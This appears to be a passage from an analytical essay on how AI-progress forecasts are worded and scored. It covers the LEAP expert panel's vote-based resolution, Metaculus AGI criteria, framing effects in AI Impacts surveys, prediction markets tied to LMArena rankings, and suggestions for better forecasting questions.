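One panelist might be certain that exactly 30% of the panel will choose "slow", while another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 30%, and both should answer 30% because the institute scores them by squared error. But the first panelist thinks "slow" has no chance of being the most popular of the three answers, since that takes more than a third of the vote, while the second gives it a 30% chance.

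The answers of these two panelists equal the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "slow". Most readers of the report would have taken the published numbers to mean something else.

Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, and a blogger who writes as titotal worked through an example in which someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to say progress was rapid if it was, and 20% to say so if it wasn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, which is the first section's price formula applied to votes. If the institute scored answers by absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20%. The same belief can therefore justify an answer of 20% or 36%, depending on the scoring rule, and neither equals the person's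 23% probability of rapid progress.

Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question filled three and a half pages, and at least one respondent, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of each scenario and others gave the probability that it would win the vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

The institute chose this wording so that it could score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that asking people to predict the panel's votes separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what they expect their peers to think. titotal replied that a single number can't separate the two. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who thinks the scenario has an even chance of coming true and trusts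 the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Karger objected that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the other results. That seems fair, since the report had 18 questions. But only a few were about AI progress as a whole, and this one attracted much of the attention.

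A later wave drew a similar objection. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), from Good Judgment, a company that works with many superforecasters, argues that the institute's summary made them sound more confident in AI forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment had a commercial reason to object, since it sells human forecasts. Still, readers are more likely to see a summary than an appendix with the exact question.

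### Is "slow" already here?

The disagreement about the scenarios may be harder to fix. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can book a family holiday, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard called this "nearly AGI or AGI outright". Murphy and colleagues described the same scenario as a plateau close to current abilities. One of the report's authors said some people thought the scenario had already happened.

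These people read the same text in the same year. If they can't agree on what it describes in 2025, the 2030 vote will partly measure how panelists interpret the text. A panelist most impressed by programming could choose "rapid", while one still waiting for AI to handle the dishwasher could choose "slow", even if they agree about what every AI system can do.

Bouchard also worried that calling such an advanced scenario "slow" would make people expect more progress. The same report author replied, in a personal capacity, that panelists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. This means panelists can answer the question, but it doesn't show whether the label affected their answers. To find out, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios. The author said that LEAP was including some tests of framing.

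### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus lists specific tests instead of using a vote. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The system must also score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, do well on the SAT's mathematics section, and learn to explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

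The question on the first general AI system has harder requirements. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it, score highly on MMLU and a set of programming problems, and be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from the kit's instructions.

These lists leave less to interpretation than LEAP's definition, but the question resolves only when a single system meets every requirement. If each of four requirements has an independent 80% chance of being met by a certain date, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A forecast for the whole list depends mostly on whichever requirement is met last, which could easily be the model car. A capable system might also exist for years before anyone arranges a two-hour Turing test with suitable judges, and the median date includes that wait.

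Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that Metaculus's medians had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even with robotics included, which would put the harder question's median at around 2030. On July 26, 2026, Metaculus itself listed August 2028 for the weaker question (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the harder one (about 1,900).

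The harder question's median seems to have moved a couple of years later during a period of rapid progress on most benchmarks. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about language and programming but less optimistic about robots, or about anyone running the full set of tests. Readers can't tell which from a single date, but they could from separate questions on each requirement.

### Sixty-nine years from one change of wording

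The research group AI Impacts runs large surveys of AI researchers about the future of their field. No judge decides these questions and nobody scores the answers, so respondents have no reason to guess what a panel will think. But they also get no reward for answering carefully, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The dates are 69 years apart, but they should be close, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

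The gap surprised the people who ran the survey, and they couldn't fully explain it. Respondents who got the question about occupations considered several specific jobs before answering it, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of social barriers to automation, although the question was about what machines could do.

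Sarma and colleagues add that the framing can shift forecast dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The median for all tasks had moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey, and the median for all occupations 48 years earlier. The wording stayed the same between surveys, so the direction of both changes is informative, but the dates are much less reliable.

Probability estimates can be even more sensitive than date estimates to how a question is asked. In a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Experts who already have an opinion may be less affected, but anyone who asks about rare outcomes should try both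 forms before publishing results from either.

### Betting on the "best" model

Polymarket and Kalshi have listed contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. These contracts have typically paid according to rank in LMArena's popular vote. This gives traders a clear rule and a quick result, but the vote measures popularity with LMArena's users, and the top-ranked model may not be the best at mathematics or programming.

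Paying by rank also turns tiny differences in rating into large differences in payout. On LMArena's scale, a model rated one point above another should win about 50.1% of their contests, but its contract pays a dollar and the other model's pays nothing. Suppose one model is truly three points better, and each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of five points. The weaker model will then rank higher about a third of the time. A price of 67 cents on the stronger model would be an excellent forecast of the ranking, but readers could easily mistake it for doubt about a much bigger difference in quality.

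A contract on the gap between two ratings would be more informative. The rules would also need to specify what happens if two models tie and which version of the ranking counts, since LMArena publishes one that adjusts for length and formatting.

### What insiders know

Private information about AI is unusually concentrated. Developers know the scores of models they haven't released, and LMArena's staff can see how those models do in private tests. METR evaluated Mythos in March 2026, so its staff could have had a good idea of the result when LEAP asked its panel about it in April. OpenAI's managers know the company's plans and control the outcome of a contract on whether it will announce AGI.

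| Forecast | What outsiders don't know | How insiders could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP on benchmarks | Scores of unreleased models | Forecast, but often not explain why |
| LEAP on AGI | How panelists will interpret the definition | State their standards openly |
| Metaculus | Unreleased models and planned tests | Forecast without giving their real name |
| AI Impacts | Unpublished research | Answer the survey, with no reward for accuracy |
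| "Best" model contracts | Private test results and release dates | Trade, unless an employer or exchange forbids it |

Employers usually require staff to keep such information confidential, and Kalshi's rules ban trading on material information that isn't public. The ban protects other traders, who would otherwise lose money to people who already know the answer. But it also makes the price less informative, because in theory one trader who knows the outcome can be enough to correct it.

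A median gives little weight to inside information held by a few forecasters. Suppose 10 of LEAP's 339 experts have seen an unreleased model score 60% on a benchmark, while most of the others expect about 14%. If the ten report what they know, the median moves up only about five places in the ranked list of answers. In a market, the same ten people could keep buying until the price changed. The median has an advantage when the ten are wrong or want to make their employer look good.

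LEAP's panel includes senior technical staff from leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of people from industry, computer science, economics and policy were small and rarely significant. The industry experts may have had little private information about the outcomes, or they may have kept what they knew out of their answers. Either way, the panel's forecasts are probably best read as what well-informed people think from public evidence.

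### Writing better questions

Question writers could avoid many of these problems cheaply. The evidence for the available remedies is uneven:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask about several measures of the same concept | Common in tournaments, but no direct test of the benefit |
| Name the judge, and a successor for long questions | The tournament named Bostrom, but that question is still open |
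| Fix the version of the test and the date by which evidence must appear | Disputed contracts show the cost of leaving these out |
| Ask separately about the judge's errors | Proposed by titotal, untested |
| Give different wordings to random groups | Tested, with very large differences |
| Compare the same people over time | LEAP has done this over nine months |
| Show the current trend beside the forecasts | The trend formula did at least as well as the tournament's median |

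The most useful untested idea is to ask forecasters about the judge's errors. titotal suggests asking forecasters for their own probability of each scenario, the chance that the panel will choose it, and the share of the panel that would agree if it happened. The institute can score the second answer and sometimes the third. Nobody can score the first, which is the answer most readers want.

Comparing the answers would also expose misunderstandings. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with probability 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Their forecast that the panel will choose "rapid" should then be 36%. If they say 23% instead, they have probably forgotten that the panel can make mistakes, and the survey software could point this out before they submit. But the extra questions would lengthen surveys that already take LEAP's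 experts a median of 44 minutes each.

Forecasting several measures helps only if the forecasts can be wrong independently of each other. The tournament had four measures of AI progress, and one mistaken belief about language models led to bad forecasts on all of them. For AGI, a better set might combine an expert vote, a fixed list of tests and a measure of how much paid work AI does without supervision. If forecasters expected AI to pass the tests in 2030 and the experts to vote that AGI had arrived in 2050, readers would learn that much of the delay came from the panel or from the broader definition.

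Question writers could also measure a panel's standards before there is anything to vote on, by describing ten imaginary AI systems, from obviously limited to obviously general, and asking each panelist which ones count as AGI. Forecasters would then know roughly where the panel draws the line. If the organisers repeated the exercise every few years with the same descriptions, any change in the answers would have to come from the panel rather than from progress in AI. Survey researchers already use short descriptions like these to compare how strictly different people apply a rating scale.
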